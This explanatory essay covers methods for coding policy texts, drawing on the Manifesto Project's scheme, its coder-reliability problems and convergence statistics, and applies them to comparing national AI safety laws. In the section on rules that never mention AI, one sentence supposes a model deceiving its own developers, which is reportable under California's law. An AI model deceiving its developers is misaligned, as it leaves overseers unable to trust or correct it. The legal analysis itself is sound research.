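# Coding AI governance texts reliably: what manifesto research teaches about measuring convergence between national AI safety regimes

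## How are policy texts turned into comparable data?

Content analysis turns texts into data. Researchers divide documents into pieces, give each piece a code from a prepared list, and count the codes. Political scientists have long used it to compare party programmes, speeches and laws. More recently, researchers have used it to ask whether national AI safety regimes are converging, or growing more alike. These regimes are the laws, regulations, standards and official policies by which countries address dangers from AI systems. The best-documented precedent for such a comparison is the Manifesto Project, which has coded party election programmes since 1979.

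### From document to score

Researchers first choose the documents. For AI rules, they have to decide whether a country's regime includes only its statutes or also regulators' guidance, technical standards and the national AI strategy. A country that regulates mainly through standards will appear to have almost no AI rules in a study that collects only statutes.

Researchers then divide each document into coding units, the pieces of text that receive a code. A unit may be a sentence, a legal provision or a whole document. Benoit (2011) notes in *Day 3*, a set of lecture slides on classical content analysis, that a computer can split a text at fixed marks such as spaces and get the same result every time, but the pieces may not match anything a political scientist wants to count. Trained readers can split the text by meaning, but they will not all split it in the same places.

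The next step is to write a codebook, which contains the definitions, rules and examples that coders use to assign codes. For example, an entry for mandatory testing of AI models would define what counts as a test, specify whether a recommendation to test qualifies, and include one or two borderline passages. Benoit thinks researchers can reach a workable scheme only by redrafting it repeatedly and having human coders test its reliability at each round.

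Coders then read each unit and apply the codebook. Traditionally, coders are people, often students or country specialists. An LLM coder is a large language model that receives the codes, the rules and a passage in a prompt and returns a code. For example, in *Right Domain, Wrong Code*, Li and Fang (2026) gave eight models the titles of 56 codes, a set of decision rules and eight short examples, and asked for one code per statement with no explanation.

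To check agreement, researchers have at least two coders work independently on the same units. They usually report a statistic such as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

The last step is to aggregate the codes into a score for each country and year. Suppose country A's AI laws contained 200 provisions in both 2023 and 2025, and coders assigned the code for mandatory testing to 10 of them in 2023 and 30 in 2025. Its score rose from 5 to 15 percent. If country B scored 15 percent in both years, the gap closed from ten points to zero, and a researcher might well report convergence. But if the 2025 coders interpreted the code more broadly than the 2023 coders, the same figures could appear even if the law had not changed.

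### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently independent coders using the same codebook assign the same codes. Validity is how well those codes measure the concept being studied. Benoit illustrates the difference with a deliberately absurd procedure in which coders label every unit of every text "Economic growth: positive". The coders would agree perfectly but learn nothing about the texts.

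The same thing can happen with a codebook that looks sensible. Suppose its rule is that a provision binds AI developers whenever it contains the word "shall". Two coders could apply this rule to a hundred provisions and agree on every one. If one of those provisions said that the ministry shall publish voluntary guidance for developers, both coders would follow the rule and mark it as binding on developers, even though it binds only the ministry.

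Repeating the coding will not expose this kind of error. Benoit's slides distinguish three tests of reliability. The weakest checks whether one coder is consistent when coding the same text twice. In the second, different coders apply the same instructions to the same text. The strongest compares a coder's work with reference labels, which are codes that the researchers take to be correct. Even this test misses errors in the reference labels themselves, and an expert who wrote the rule about "shall" would presumably have followed it when preparing them.

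Low reliability is still a serious problem. If two coders often disagree about the same provision, at least one of them is often wrong, and the score depends on who did the coding. Researchers therefore need good agreement between coders before they can trust a measure, as well as an argument from outside the coding that it captures what they care about. Benoit adds that reliability and validity often conflict, because only human judgment can ultimately establish validity, and human judgment is unreliable.

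### The Manifesto Project

The political scientist David Robertson published a first version of the project's coding scheme in 1976, for a study of party competition in Britain. According to the project's handbook for coders, *Manifesto Coding Instructions* (Volkens, 2002), scholars who wanted to compare party competition across countries formed the Manifesto Research Group in 1979 and revised the scheme to fit more countries. The project was later renamed the Comparative Manifestos Project (CMP) and then, in 2009, Manifesto Research on Political Representation (MARPOR). Its 2019 data release, the *Manifesto Project Main Dataset (Party Preferences)* (Volkens, Krause et al., 2019), covered 4,456 manifestos from 1,133 parties and 738 elections.

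The project aims to measure the policy positions of parties across countries within a common framework. Volkens gives several reasons for using election programmes: they cover a wide range of issues, party conventions usually ratify them, they represent the whole party rather than one faction, and a new one appears before every election, which gives researchers a series over time. When a party publishes no programme, the project codes a substitute, such as a leader's speech.

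The coders are country experts, usually political scientists who are native speakers of the language. In *The Manifesto Corpus*, Merz, Regel and Lewandowski (2016) describe a training process with extensive feedback from a supervisor. But only one expert codes each manifesto, as Benoit, Conway and colleagues (2016) note in *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis*, and when several experts coded the same text in experiments, their agreement was low.

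The coding unit is the quasi-sentence, a stretch of text that makes one political statement and is never longer than one sentence. Coders keep a sentence whole if it makes only one point, however long it is, and split it if it makes more. Volkens's handbook gives the example "We will cut taxes and reduce our military forces", which coders split in two because it contains two pledges.

Coders then assign each quasi-sentence one of 56 main categories, or the code 000 if none fits. The categories fall into seven domains: external relations, freedom and democracy, political system, economy, welfare and quality of life, fabric of society, and social groups. Because this is single-label coding, the handbook needs tie-breaking rules for units that fit more than one category. A promise of more social security for workers could go under "Labour Groups: positive" or "Welfare State Expansion". It is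 coded as welfare because a specific policy takes precedence over a social group. Pledges to farmers are an exception and go under "Agriculture" whatever the policy. The handbook allows two codes only when a party discusses European policy in terms of its national or regional effects.

Once the coder has finished, the project calculates the percentage of the manifesto's quasi-sentences in each category. This measure is based on saliency theory, which holds that parties compete mainly by stressing different issues, so the share of a manifesto devoted to an issue indicates the party's position.

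Most users of the data want something simpler than 56 percentages, and they usually turn to the project's left-right scale, known as RILE:

RILE = 100 × (R − L) / N

Here R and L are the numbers of quasi-sentences in the 13 categories the scale treats as right-wing and the 13 it treats as left-wing, and N is the total number of quasi-sentences, including those in neither group. The scale's source code, *RILE*, lists the categories. Those on the right include free enterprise, law and order, and limits on the welfare state, while those on the left include market regulation, nationalisation and welfare expansion. A score of 100 means every quasi-sentence is right-wing, and −100 means every one is left-wing.

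A short passage on foreign policy, which Volkens uses to train coders, is enough to show the whole path from text to score. It contains seven quasi-sentences:

| Pledge | Code | Side in RILE |
|---|---|---|
| New initiatives in international policy | 107 Internationalism: positive | Left |
| Promotion of peace | 106 Peace | Left |
| A ban on chemical weapons | 105 Military: negative | Left |
| No deployment of cruise missiles | 105 Military: negative | Left |
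| Talks on removing nuclear bases | 105 Military: negative | Left |
| More aid to developing countries | 107 Internationalism: positive | Left |
| Protection for the status of refugees | 201 Freedom and Human Rights | Right |

If this were the entire manifesto, 43 percent of it would be negative about the military, 29 percent would favour internationalism, and 14 percent each would support peace and human rights. One statement falls on the right and six on the left, so RILE is 100 × (1 − 6) / 7, or about −71. The last row also shows that a real coding scheme can be reliable without being valid. Coders could agree on all seven codes, and the promise to protect refugees would still move the party's score to the right, because the scale puts freedom and human rights on that side.

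The score also depends on N, the total number of sentences. In *Scaling Policy Preferences from Coded Political Texts*, Lowe, Benoit and colleagues (2011) give the example of a 200-sentence manifesto with 100 right-wing sentences and no left-wing ones, which scores 50. If the party adds 50 sentences on subjects that belong to neither side, the score falls to 40, even though the party has not changed anything it said before.

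### How far the comparison with AI law goes

Like the Manifesto Project, a study of national AI safety regimes needs one coding scheme that works across many countries and languages and stays the same long enough to show change. Li and Fang's benchmark draws on manifestos from 2018 to 2025, covering 48 countries and 32 languages under the same 56 main categories. They point out that merging or redefining a scheme's categories changes what it measures.

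It is hard to improve a coding scheme while keeping it comparable with older data, a difficulty Benoit calls "The Big Problem". When the Manifesto Project began to code parties in the new democracies of Central and Eastern Europe, their programmes dealt with matters such as privatisation vouchers and the return of confiscated property. The project added subcategories inside the existing categories, so that the new codes could always be combined into the old ones. Coders created too many, more than 80, and the project later merged 30 of them back into the main categories because they were almost empty, and kept 53. AI policy changes faster than party politics, and a codebook from 2020 would probably have no entry for rules that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Subcategories look like a sensible way to add one.

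The comparison is weaker for the texts themselves. A manifesto states a party's intentions. *Party manifestos* (Lehmann, 2025) describes it as a way for parties to tell voters and rivals what they want, guide their members of parliament, and support party unity. A law creates duties, and the number of sentences about a duty is a poor guide to its importance. A ban on a dangerous practice may take one line, while the procedure for appointing an advisory board takes two pages. Measuring percentages of text has at least a theory behind it for manifestos, but here it would make the advisory board look far more important than the ban.

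Laws also define their terms and refer to other provisions, so a single provision often makes little sense alone. Article 16 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to ensure that those systems meet the requirements in another section of the Act. A coder who reads only that clause cannot tell who counts as a provider (the definition is in Article 3), which systems are high-risk (Article 6 and two annexes) or what the requirements are. Manifesto coders, by contrast, can usually understand a pledge from its own words and the surrounding paragraph, and Volkens tells them to leave out tables of contents, statistics and section headings. A coder of laws who skipped the definitions and annexes would miss much of the substance.

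Finally, legislators amend laws, whereas a party writes a new manifesto for each election and leaves the old one unchanged. Each manifesto therefore has one date and one set of codes. The text of a statute in force may differ from year to year, so researchers who want a score for 2025 have to reconstruct the version that applied then. A provision's effect can also change while its wording stays the same. Article 7 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to add uses to one of the annexes that determine which systems are high-risk. If it does, Article 16 will cover more systems, but a coder who compares the text of Article 16 before and after will find no difference.

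## What would show that national AI safety regimes are converging?

Convergence is a change over time. If in 2026 two countries both require companies to report serious AI accidents, they have converged in that respect only if their rules were less alike before. Knill (2005), in *Cross-national policy convergence*, defines the term as any increase in the similarity of one or more characteristics of a policy, across a given set of jurisdictions, over a given period. Anyone who claims that AI regimes are converging therefore has to say which characteristic, which countries and which years.

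Knill's examples of characteristics are objectives, instruments and settings. For AI, an objective might be to stop models from helping people make weapons, an instrument might be a compulsory test before release, and a setting might be the amount of computing power above which a developer has to run the test. Colin Bennett's review article *What Is Policy Convergence and What Causes It?* (1991) also covered how governments make policy and what effects it has. The choice of characteristics can change how much convergence a study finds. Holzinger's *Methodological Pitfalls of Convergence Analysis* (2006) compared 40 environmental policies in 24 countries between 1970 and 2000. Over the whole period, her convergence score was 0.27 for whether countries had a policy at all but only 0.12 for its exact settings, such as emission limits.

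Convergence also does not show what caused it. Holzinger and Knill (2005), in *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence*, list five possible causes: a powerful outsider imposes a policy, countries agree to harmonise their laws, they compete for business, they exchange ideas, or they solve the same problem independently. If South Korea's AI rules come to resemble the European Union's, the resemblance alone does not show that South Korea copied the EU.

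### Four measures that can disagree

Researchers commonly measure convergence in four ways, each named after a Greek letter. Suppose three countries each receive a score from 0 to 100 for the strictness of their rules on testing AI models. Between 2023 and 2026, country A passes a demanding law, B does nothing and C relaxes its rules slightly.

| Country | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 80 |
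| B | 40 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 50 |

Sigma convergence is a fall in the spread of scores. The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation:

σₜ = √[ Σ (yᵢₜ − ȳₜ)² / n ]

Here yᵢₜ is the score of country i in year t, ȳₜ is the average score that year, and n is the number of countries. Some researchers use the coefficient of variation instead, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the average.

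Beta convergence occurs when laggards catch up. Stefanini, Nikiforova and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Convergence in the European Union with the convergEU Package for R*, estimate it with a regression of each country's growth on its starting level:

ln(yᵢ,₂₀₂₆) − ln(yᵢ,₂₀₂₃) = β₀ + β₁ ln(yᵢ,₂₀₂₃) + εᵢ

A negative β₁ means countries with low starting scores grew faster. Three countries are too few for a test of statistical significance, so only the sign matters in this example. The formula needs adapting for AI law because a country with no rules scores zero, and zero has no logarithm. A researcher could use plain differences between scores instead.

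Gamma convergence is a change in the rank order of countries. Boyle and McCarthy, in *Simple Measures of Convergence in Per Capita GDP*, compare each later year with the first:

γ = var(rᵢ,₂₀₂₃ + rᵢ,₂₀₂₆) / var(2 rᵢ,₂₀₂₃)

Here r is a country's rank and var is the variance across countries. The index equals 1 if the order stays the same and falls towards 0 as countries change places.

Delta convergence is a fall in the total distance from a model. Stefanini and colleagues credit the idea to Heichel, Pape and Sommerer (2005), in *Is there convergence in convergence research?*:

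δₜ = Σ (mₜ − yᵢₜ)

The model's score, m, may be that of the highest-scoring country in each year or a fixed target.

| Measure | 2023 | 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma, standard deviation | 16.3 | 17.0 | Divergence |
| Sigma, coefficient of variation | 41% | 30% | Convergence |
| Beta, slope β₁ over the period | – | −1.49 | Convergence |
| Gamma, rank index | 1 | 0.25 | Convergence |
| Delta, distance from the highest score | 60 | 70 | Divergence |
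| Delta, distance from a fixed target of 100 | 180 | 130 | Convergence |

Even the two versions of sigma give different results. The standard deviation grew slightly, but the average grew much more, so the spread shrank relative to the average. Stefanini and colleagues recommend the standard deviation unless a researcher needs to compare different indicators. Delta depends on which model the countries are compared with. B and C fell further behind the highest score, which rose from 60 to 80, but the three countries together moved closer to 100.

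Of these measures, the standard deviation shows growing similarity most directly. Beta measures whether countries with weak rules are strengthening them faster than the rest, which can happen without the group becoming more similar. In this example, A overtook everyone and ended up as far from B as C had once been from A. Gamma is the weakest evidence of similarity, since countries can swap places without getting any closer. Boyle and McCarthy borrow the example of a football league, where the teams' ranks change from year to year but the spread of ranks is fixed. In their data on low-income countries from 1960 to 1992, countries overtook one another while their incomes grew further apart, with the rank index falling to 0.70 and the index of income spread rising from 1 to 1.32.

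### When a falling spread misleads

Plümper and Schneider (2009), in *The Analysis of Policy Convergence*, warned that researchers who infer convergence from falling variance, the sigma measure, can easily reach the wrong conclusion. One reason is that a single figure for all countries can hide the formation of blocs. Suppose four countries score 0, 40, 60 and 100, and three years later they score 20, 20, 80 and 80. The standard deviation has fallen from 36 to 30, but the gap between the two middle countries has grown from 20 points to 60. In AI policy, a strict bloc and a permissive one could form in this way even as the standard deviation fell.

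A single country can also reverse the result. Holzinger found that limits on sulphur in gas oil diverged across 17 countries in the 1990s, with the coefficient of variation rising from 0.77 to 0.98. Without Bulgaria, it fell from 0.49 to 0.18. Studies of AI regimes often compare only a few countries, so one unusual country would probably matter even more.

Chance can create a similar illusion for beta. A country whose score is unusually low one year for a temporary reason will tend to score closer to the average the next time, and this will look like catching up in the regression. Coding errors can have the same effect.

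Holzinger and Knill also recommend reporting the direction of convergence, meaning whether the average became stricter or laxer. The average can become laxer even when few countries relax their rules. In Holzinger's example, the average limit on coliform bacteria in bathing water rose from 1,000 per 100 millilitres in 1970 to 8,000 in 2000, although only Finland and Sweden had relaxed their limits. Most of the other countries had adopted a limit for the first time. The average strictness of AI laws could likewise fall because countries legislating for the first time pass mild laws, even if no country weakens an existing one.

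Newcomers raise the harder question of how to compare two countries that both have no policy. Holzinger compares countries in pairs, which works for yes-or-no data as well as numbers. A pair scores 1 if both countries have a policy and 0 if only one does. When she also gave 0 to pairs in which neither country had the policy, similarity across her 24 countries rose from 3 percent of the maximum in 1970 to 65 percent in 2000. When she gave those pairs 1, similarity fell from 82 to 74 percent over the same period, so the measure no longer showed convergence.

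Holzinger prefers the first method because it fits the history of environmental policy, in which countries that began with almost no policy gradually adopted the same measures. Most countries began the 2020s with almost no AI safety law, so the choice of method matters just as much here. But some governments have considered and rejected binding AI rules, and two governments that did so have similar policies. A codebook could distinguish "no decision yet" from "decided not to regulate", and a study should report the result under both methods.

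### From a mention to an enforced duty

All these measures need a score, which depends on what coders look for in a text. A government's AI strategy might mention that AI systems can cause serious accidents. It might also take a position, for example that companies should report such accidents. A statute might turn that position into a duty, but the duty may not be in force yet, or nobody may enforce it.

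Studies that mix these levels can find agreement where there is none. If one country's strategy proposes compulsory reporting and another's rejects it, a count of mentions gives both countries the same score.

Duties also differ in strength, sometimes between two versions of the same article. Article 4 of the EU's AI Act originally required companies that provide or use AI systems to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. The Digital Omnibus on AI (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) reduced this to a duty to take measures that help staff learn about AI. The article's number, subject and addressees stayed the same, so a yes-or-no code for "AI literacy duty" would miss the change.

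The Omnibus also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes as its most significant change. According to the regulation's preamble, this was mainly because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that would supervise and assess AI systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI* puts the delay at 16 months for high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring or education, and 12 months for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that other parts of the Act kept their dates. The Omnibus also added new bans.

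| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Original bans and AI literacy duty | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
| Fines for providers of those models | 2 August 2026 |
| New bans on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

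Some dates also depend on the product. Providers of AI systems that generate images, sound, video or text had to start marking their output as artificial on 2 August 2026. But *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that systems already on the market had until 2 December.

A record that contains only "EU, risk management for high-risk AI, 2024" is therefore of little use. It should include the date of adoption, the date from which companies must comply, any grace period, the date from which regulators can impose fines, and the date of each amendment. Whether a study finds convergence can depend on which date it uses. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which became law in January 2025 and took effect a year later, requires risk management for "high-impact" AI. A study that uses adoption dates would find that both the EU and South Korea had such a duty in 2025, while one that uses application dates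 would find that South Korea but not the EU had one in 2026.

Enforcement is the hardest of these to code, because the text of a law shows only who may punish whom. Researchers need other records to find out whether regulators actually inspect and fine companies. Holzinger and Knill analyse only the policies governments adopt, and they warn that adopting a programme is a poor predictor of implementing it. Researchers who code laws can limit their analysis in the same way, provided they claim convergence of laws and not of practice.

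### One duty in four jurisdictions

A single yes-or-no code can cover more than one duty. The AI Act, for example, contains two duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces product rules. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those the Act classes as posing systemic risk, to report to the European Commission's AI Office.

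California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. South Korea's AI Basic Act also uses a computing threshold for its safety duties. China's closest general rules are the national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, which the Cyberspace Administration issued in 2025. The table gives these three sets of rules as they first took effect, and a coder would need to check them for later amendments.

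| Rule | Who must act | What triggers the duty | Report and deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental-rights law | National authority, within 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the gravest disruptions | Applies from August 2026, high-risk classification from December 2027 |
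| EU, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | AI Office, without undue delay | Applies from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| California | Developers of frontier models | Among others, catastrophic harm, or loss of control that causes death or injury | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger | In force from January 2026 |
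| South Korea | Operators of AI systems above the computing threshold | Safety incidents, which the operator must monitor and respond to | Results of safety measures go to the science ministry; no separate deadline for each incident | In force from January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year for fines |
| China | Network operators | Cybersecurity incidents above a set level of severity | Authorities, within 1 to 4 hours depending on the operator | In force from November 2025 |

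The Omnibus did not postpone Article 73, so it has applied since August 2026. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the provisions that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. On the most natural reading, the duty is in force but does not yet bind anyone. A coder who checked only the date of Article 73 would record it as already binding providers.

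California's reporting rule matches the EU's Article 55 better than Article 73, even though Article 73 shares its general deadline of 15 days and Article 55 sets no fixed number of days. Article 73 and the California rule cover different companies. A hiring tool that systematically discriminates could fall under Article 73 but would not be a matter for California's emergency office. Every developer above California's computing threshold must report, but California's penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

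Holzinger's method of comparing pairs shows the effect of these choices. The EU, California, China and South Korea form six pairs. If the code requires an AI-specific law under which companies must report individual safety incidents to an authority, only the EU and California qualify, so one pair in six is similar. China's 2023 rules on generative AI oblige providers to report illegal content they discover. If the codebook counts that as an incident, China also qualifies and the figure rises to three in six. If the researcher also includes general cybersecurity law, South Korea qualifies, because its Network Act requires online service providers to report cyberattacks on their systems. All six pairs are then similar, although no jurisdiction has changed its law.

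### Rules that never mention AI

The last of those figures depends on functional equivalence, the idea that different laws may do the same job. A general product-safety law can cover an AI system without mentioning AI. For example, the US Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 requires manufacturers to inform a federal commission immediately if a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard. That rule covers a talking toy that runs on a language model, as it does any other toy. Collections such as AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, concentrate on documents about AI, so a study that relies on one could miss the rule.

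The choice of documents can make regimes appear to converge when they haven't. Suppose country A adopts an AI act in 2024 that requires incident reports, while country B has required the same reports under product-safety law since 2010. In 2026, B copies its rule into a new AI act. A study of AI acts alone will show that the two countries differed in 2024 and converged by 2026, although companies in B have the same duty as before.

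It can also hide convergence, or make a stable regime appear to be weakening. The Omnibus allows the European Commission to limit particular AI Act requirements where EU product law already gives equivalent protection. If the Commission does so, a coder who reads only the AI Act will record that the EU has dropped a duty, even though, according to the preamble, the level of protection must not fall.

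Researchers can address this problem by comparing what rules do instead of searching for laws about AI. They can ask what a company in each country must do when its AI system injures someone, then look for the answer in product, medical, transport or cybersecurity law. This requires country experts, and people can still disagree about which rules are equivalent. For example, the Chinese and Korean cybersecurity rules would cover many attacks on an AI company's servers, but not necessarily a model that deceives its own developers, which can be a reportable incident under California's Act.

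Liability law is harder still to compare. It makes companies pay after harm has occurred, and the prospect of paying may or may not lead them to test their systems as carefully as a legal duty to test would. Coders can record that a country has strict liability for defective products, but they cannot tell from the statute how companies respond. A study that treats such a law as equivalent to a testing duty needs evidence about what companies do.

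## How reliable was the human coding of party manifestos?

Nearly every manifesto in the Manifesto Project's data had only one coder, so the published percentages don't show how much coders would disagree. A left-right score of 12 looks the same whether five experts would all have arrived at it or would have scattered between −10 and 30. To find out how much the choice of coder matters, researchers have had to run separate experiments in which several people code the same text.

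### What the published data reveal

Benoit et al. (2025) say the project has labelled more than three million sentences from 5,000 manifestos, and they consider this work too expensive to replicate.

Benoit explains in his slides that the "reliability" figure in the dataset comes from a training document that each coder codes, not from the manifestos. The project correlates the coder's percentage for each category with the percentages in a master version by Andrea Volkens. The result gives no direct information about how reliably the coder went on to code a manifesto. Errors in coding the training document can also go undetected, because the correlation uses only category totals. If the document had five units on taxes and five on schools, and a coder labelled every tax unit as schools and every school unit as taxes, both versions would show 50 percent in each of the two categories and zero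 in all the others, so the correlation would be 1.

Repeated sentences offer a rough check on the real data. In their sample of recent manifestos, Li and Fang found 590 cases in which identical quasi-sentences appeared more than once in the same manifesto. The published codes differed in 161 of them (27 percent). One person normally codes the whole manifesto, so in most of these cases the coder was presumably inconsistent. Some of the differences may be justified, because a sentence can mean something different in another chapter. Even so, 27 percent is high for a test of coders' consistency with themselves, which Benoit calls the weakest test of reliability.

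### Several coders, one text

*Coder Reliability and Misclassification in the Human Coding of Party Manifestos* (Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit, 2011) reports the best-known experiment. Volunteers whom the project had trained as coders took an online test, using excerpts from a British and a New Zealand manifesto in the project's own training materials. The text was already divided into quasi-sentences, so the coders only had to choose the codes. The paper compares their choices with the project's master coding.

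| | British text | New Zealand text |
|---|---|---|
| Coders | 17 | 12 |
| Quasi-sentences | 107 | 72 |
| Average share of codes matching the master | 47.44% | 59.95% |
| Median Cohen's kappa with the master | 0.43 | 0.54 |

The kappas come from the original study. Li and Fang calculated the percentages in 2026 from that study's released labels, excluding the same coders it did. On average, a coder disagreed with the master coding on about 56 of the 107 British units and 29 of the 72 New Zealand units.

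Cohen's kappa corrects for lucky agreement:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

pₒ is the observed share of matching codes and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With more than 50 codes to choose from, two coders seldom agree by luck, so the kappas are only a little lower than the raw percentages of agreement.

The volunteers may have taken less care than they would have when coding a manifesto for the dataset. The master coding is also one expert's reading, and some of the "errors" may be mistakes in that reading. Even if both points are true, the published data still depend heavily on who coded each manifesto.

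A passage from the New Zealand text, which Benoit reproduces with the master codes, shows how easily this can happen. The text is a programme of the National Party, then in opposition.

| Statement | Master code | Side in RILE |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation will ruin the economy | 414 Economic Orthodoxy: positive | Right |
| Fighting the rising cost of living comes first | 414 Economic Orthodoxy: positive | Right |
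| Unemployment wastes productive effort | 410 Productivity: positive | Neither |
| Support for full employment | 408 Economic Goals | Neither |
| Support for the dignity of labour | 701 Labour Groups: positive | Left |
| Unemployment is not an acceptable tool of economic management | 701 Labour Groups: positive | Left |
| The party will restore a council that brings together government, business and labour | 405 Corporatism: positive | Neither |

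Three of the seven statements are about unemployment, and the master coding puts them in three different categories. With two left and two right statements, the passage scores 0 on RILE. A coder who treated rejecting unemployment as the same goal as supporting full employment would give the sixth statement code 408, and the score would rise to 14.

Mikhaylov and colleagues also estimated reliability for individual categories and built a misclassification matrix, with a row for each correct code and a column for each code that coders chose. The matrix shows how often coders make mistakes and which wrong codes they choose. Mikhaylov and colleagues used their estimates to examine how misclassification affects the left-right scale. They concluded that misclassification was "a serious and systemic problem" and that the project should greatly simplify its coding scheme. Benoit and colleagues later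 attributed much of the unreliability to the scheme's complexity and the unclear boundaries between many of its categories.

Errors in coding single sentences carry over into the score for the whole text. In one of the tests in Benoit's slides, the master coding gave a RILE score of 25.2, while the median among the test coders was 5.96. Most of the coders placed the text much nearer the centre than the master coding did. If their scores had been scattered evenly to the left and right of the master score, the median would have been close to 25.

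### Chance in the writing of a text

Manifesto scores would be uncertain even if the coding were perfect, because a party's drafters might on another day have written three more sentences about defence and two fewer about schools, without any change in what the party wanted. Benoit, Laver and Mikhaylov (2009), in *Treating words as data with error*, estimated this variation by bootstrapping. For each manifesto, a computer draws quasi-sentences at random from the original, allowing repeats, until it has a new manifesto of the same length. It scores the new manifesto, repeats the procedure many times, and measures how much the scores vary.

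For RILE, a simple formula gives nearly the same answer if each quasi-sentence is an independent draw:

standard error ≈ 100 × √{ [p_R + p_L − (p_R − p_L)²] / N }

Here p_R and p_L are the shares of right-wing and left-wing quasi-sentences, and N is the total number of quasi-sentences in the manifesto. If 30 percent of a 200-sentence manifesto is right-wing and 20 percent is left-wing, its score is 10, with a standard error of about 5. With 1,000 sentences, the standard error falls to about 2. The difference between two manifestos of 200 sentences each has a standard error of about 7, so a gap of 10 points could easily be due to chance.

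The critics released standard errors for the project's data on a page called *CMP Random Error Estimates*, with instructions for merging them into other datasets, so researchers can allow for this uncertainty. But bootstrapping assumes the codes are correct. If a coder misread the same phrase throughout a manifesto, every simulated version will contain the misreading, and the wrong score may still have a small standard error.

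The importance of these two kinds of error depends on the type of AI policy document. A national AI strategy resembles a manifesto because its drafters could have expressed the same policy in different words and at a different length. In a statute, however, the wording is itself the rule that companies must obey. When a researcher compares what laws require, an extra clause is therefore a real difference rather than noise, and most of the error comes from the coding.

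### Party names and country names

Coders usually know whose text they are reading, and this can affect the codes they choose. In *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017) gave each of ten coders 200 statements on immigration from election manifestos. They attached party names to the statements at random and left some unlabelled.

Coders were more likely to code a statement as pro-immigration when it carried the Greens' name. The names of mainstream centre-left and centre-right parties had no effect. The populist radical right's name made coders less likely to choose the anti-immigration code, the opposite of what the party's reputation would lead one to expect. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer suggest that coders used the names as a shortcut when a statement was ambiguous.

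A country's name could affect coders in the same way. Suppose a provision states that developers "are expected to" assess the risks of their models. A coder who thinks of the European Union as a strict regulator might read this as a duty in an EU text and as advice in an American one. Coders seem unlikely to make that mistake with a plain prohibition, but AI policy documents contain a lot of language between a duty and a suggestion, and the coder would tend to err in the same direction each time.

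The Manifesto Project's use of country experts creates another problem. If a different specialist codes each country's texts, and each text is coded only once, nobody can separate the specialist's habits from the country's policies. For example, a Korean specialist who interprets "mandatory testing" broadly would make South Korea's rules look stricter.

Hiding the country's name would help only a little, because laws mention ministries, courts and other statutes throughout. Researchers could instead copy the experiment by writing ambiguous provisions without identifying details, attaching country names at random, and seeing whether the codes change.

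### Training, and the claim that errors cancel

The project's main safeguard is training. In its early years, the researchers who developed the scheme collected the data themselves and settled problems in group discussions. According to Volkens, since 1989 the project has hired coders, who work from the handbook and take a reliability test as part of their training. The project has also revised its instructions, which had reached a fifth version by 2021. In *Data quality in content analysis* (2009), Volkens and her co-authors defend relying on trained people. They argue that methods for ensuring quality have to suit the coders' task, which is to connect specific promises that differ between parties and countries with abstract categories that stay the same everywhere.

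Training probably improves agreement, but the volunteers in the experiment had been trained, and the inconsistent codes that Li and Fang found come from recent manifestos. Coders trained to match a master version also learn its mistakes, so they can agree more without coding more accurately.

Defenders of the data also argue that errors in opposite directions should cancel, because most users want a score for a whole manifesto rather than for single sentences. This argument is sound when errors are independent and equally likely to go either way. Suppose a coder makes 200 errors in a 1,000-sentence manifesto, and each moves one sentence a step to the left or right on RILE with equal probability. The errors will typically leave a net difference of about 14 sentences (the square root of 200), or 1.4 points on the scale. The typical net difference is larger in shorter texts with the same error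 rate, reaching 4.5 points in a 100-sentence manifesto with 20 errors.

If three-quarters of the errors go to the right, a manifesto's length no longer reduces their effect on the score. In the long manifesto, 150 errors push the score to the right and 50 push it to the left, which shifts it by 10 points. In the short one, 15 errors against 5 also shift it by 10 points.

Errors can even distort the score when coders favour neither side. Imagine coders who make mistakes at these rates:

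| Correct side | Coded left | Coded neither | Coded right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Neither | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Right | 10% | 20% | 70% |

In the table, coders misclassify left-wing and right-wing sentences at the same rates. Suppose a party's manifesto is 40 percent right-wing, 10 percent left-wing and 50 percent neither, so that its correct score is 30. Coders will on average classify 31.5 percent as right-wing and 13.5 percent as left-wing, for a score of 18. The score falls because the manifesto has more right-wing sentences to misclassify than left-wing ones. If the left and right percentages were swapped, the score would move from −30 to −18, so the measured gap between the two parties would be 36 points instead of 60. The test in which the median coder's score was 5.96 and the master's was 25.2 is consistent with this pattern, though a single text cannot establish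 it.

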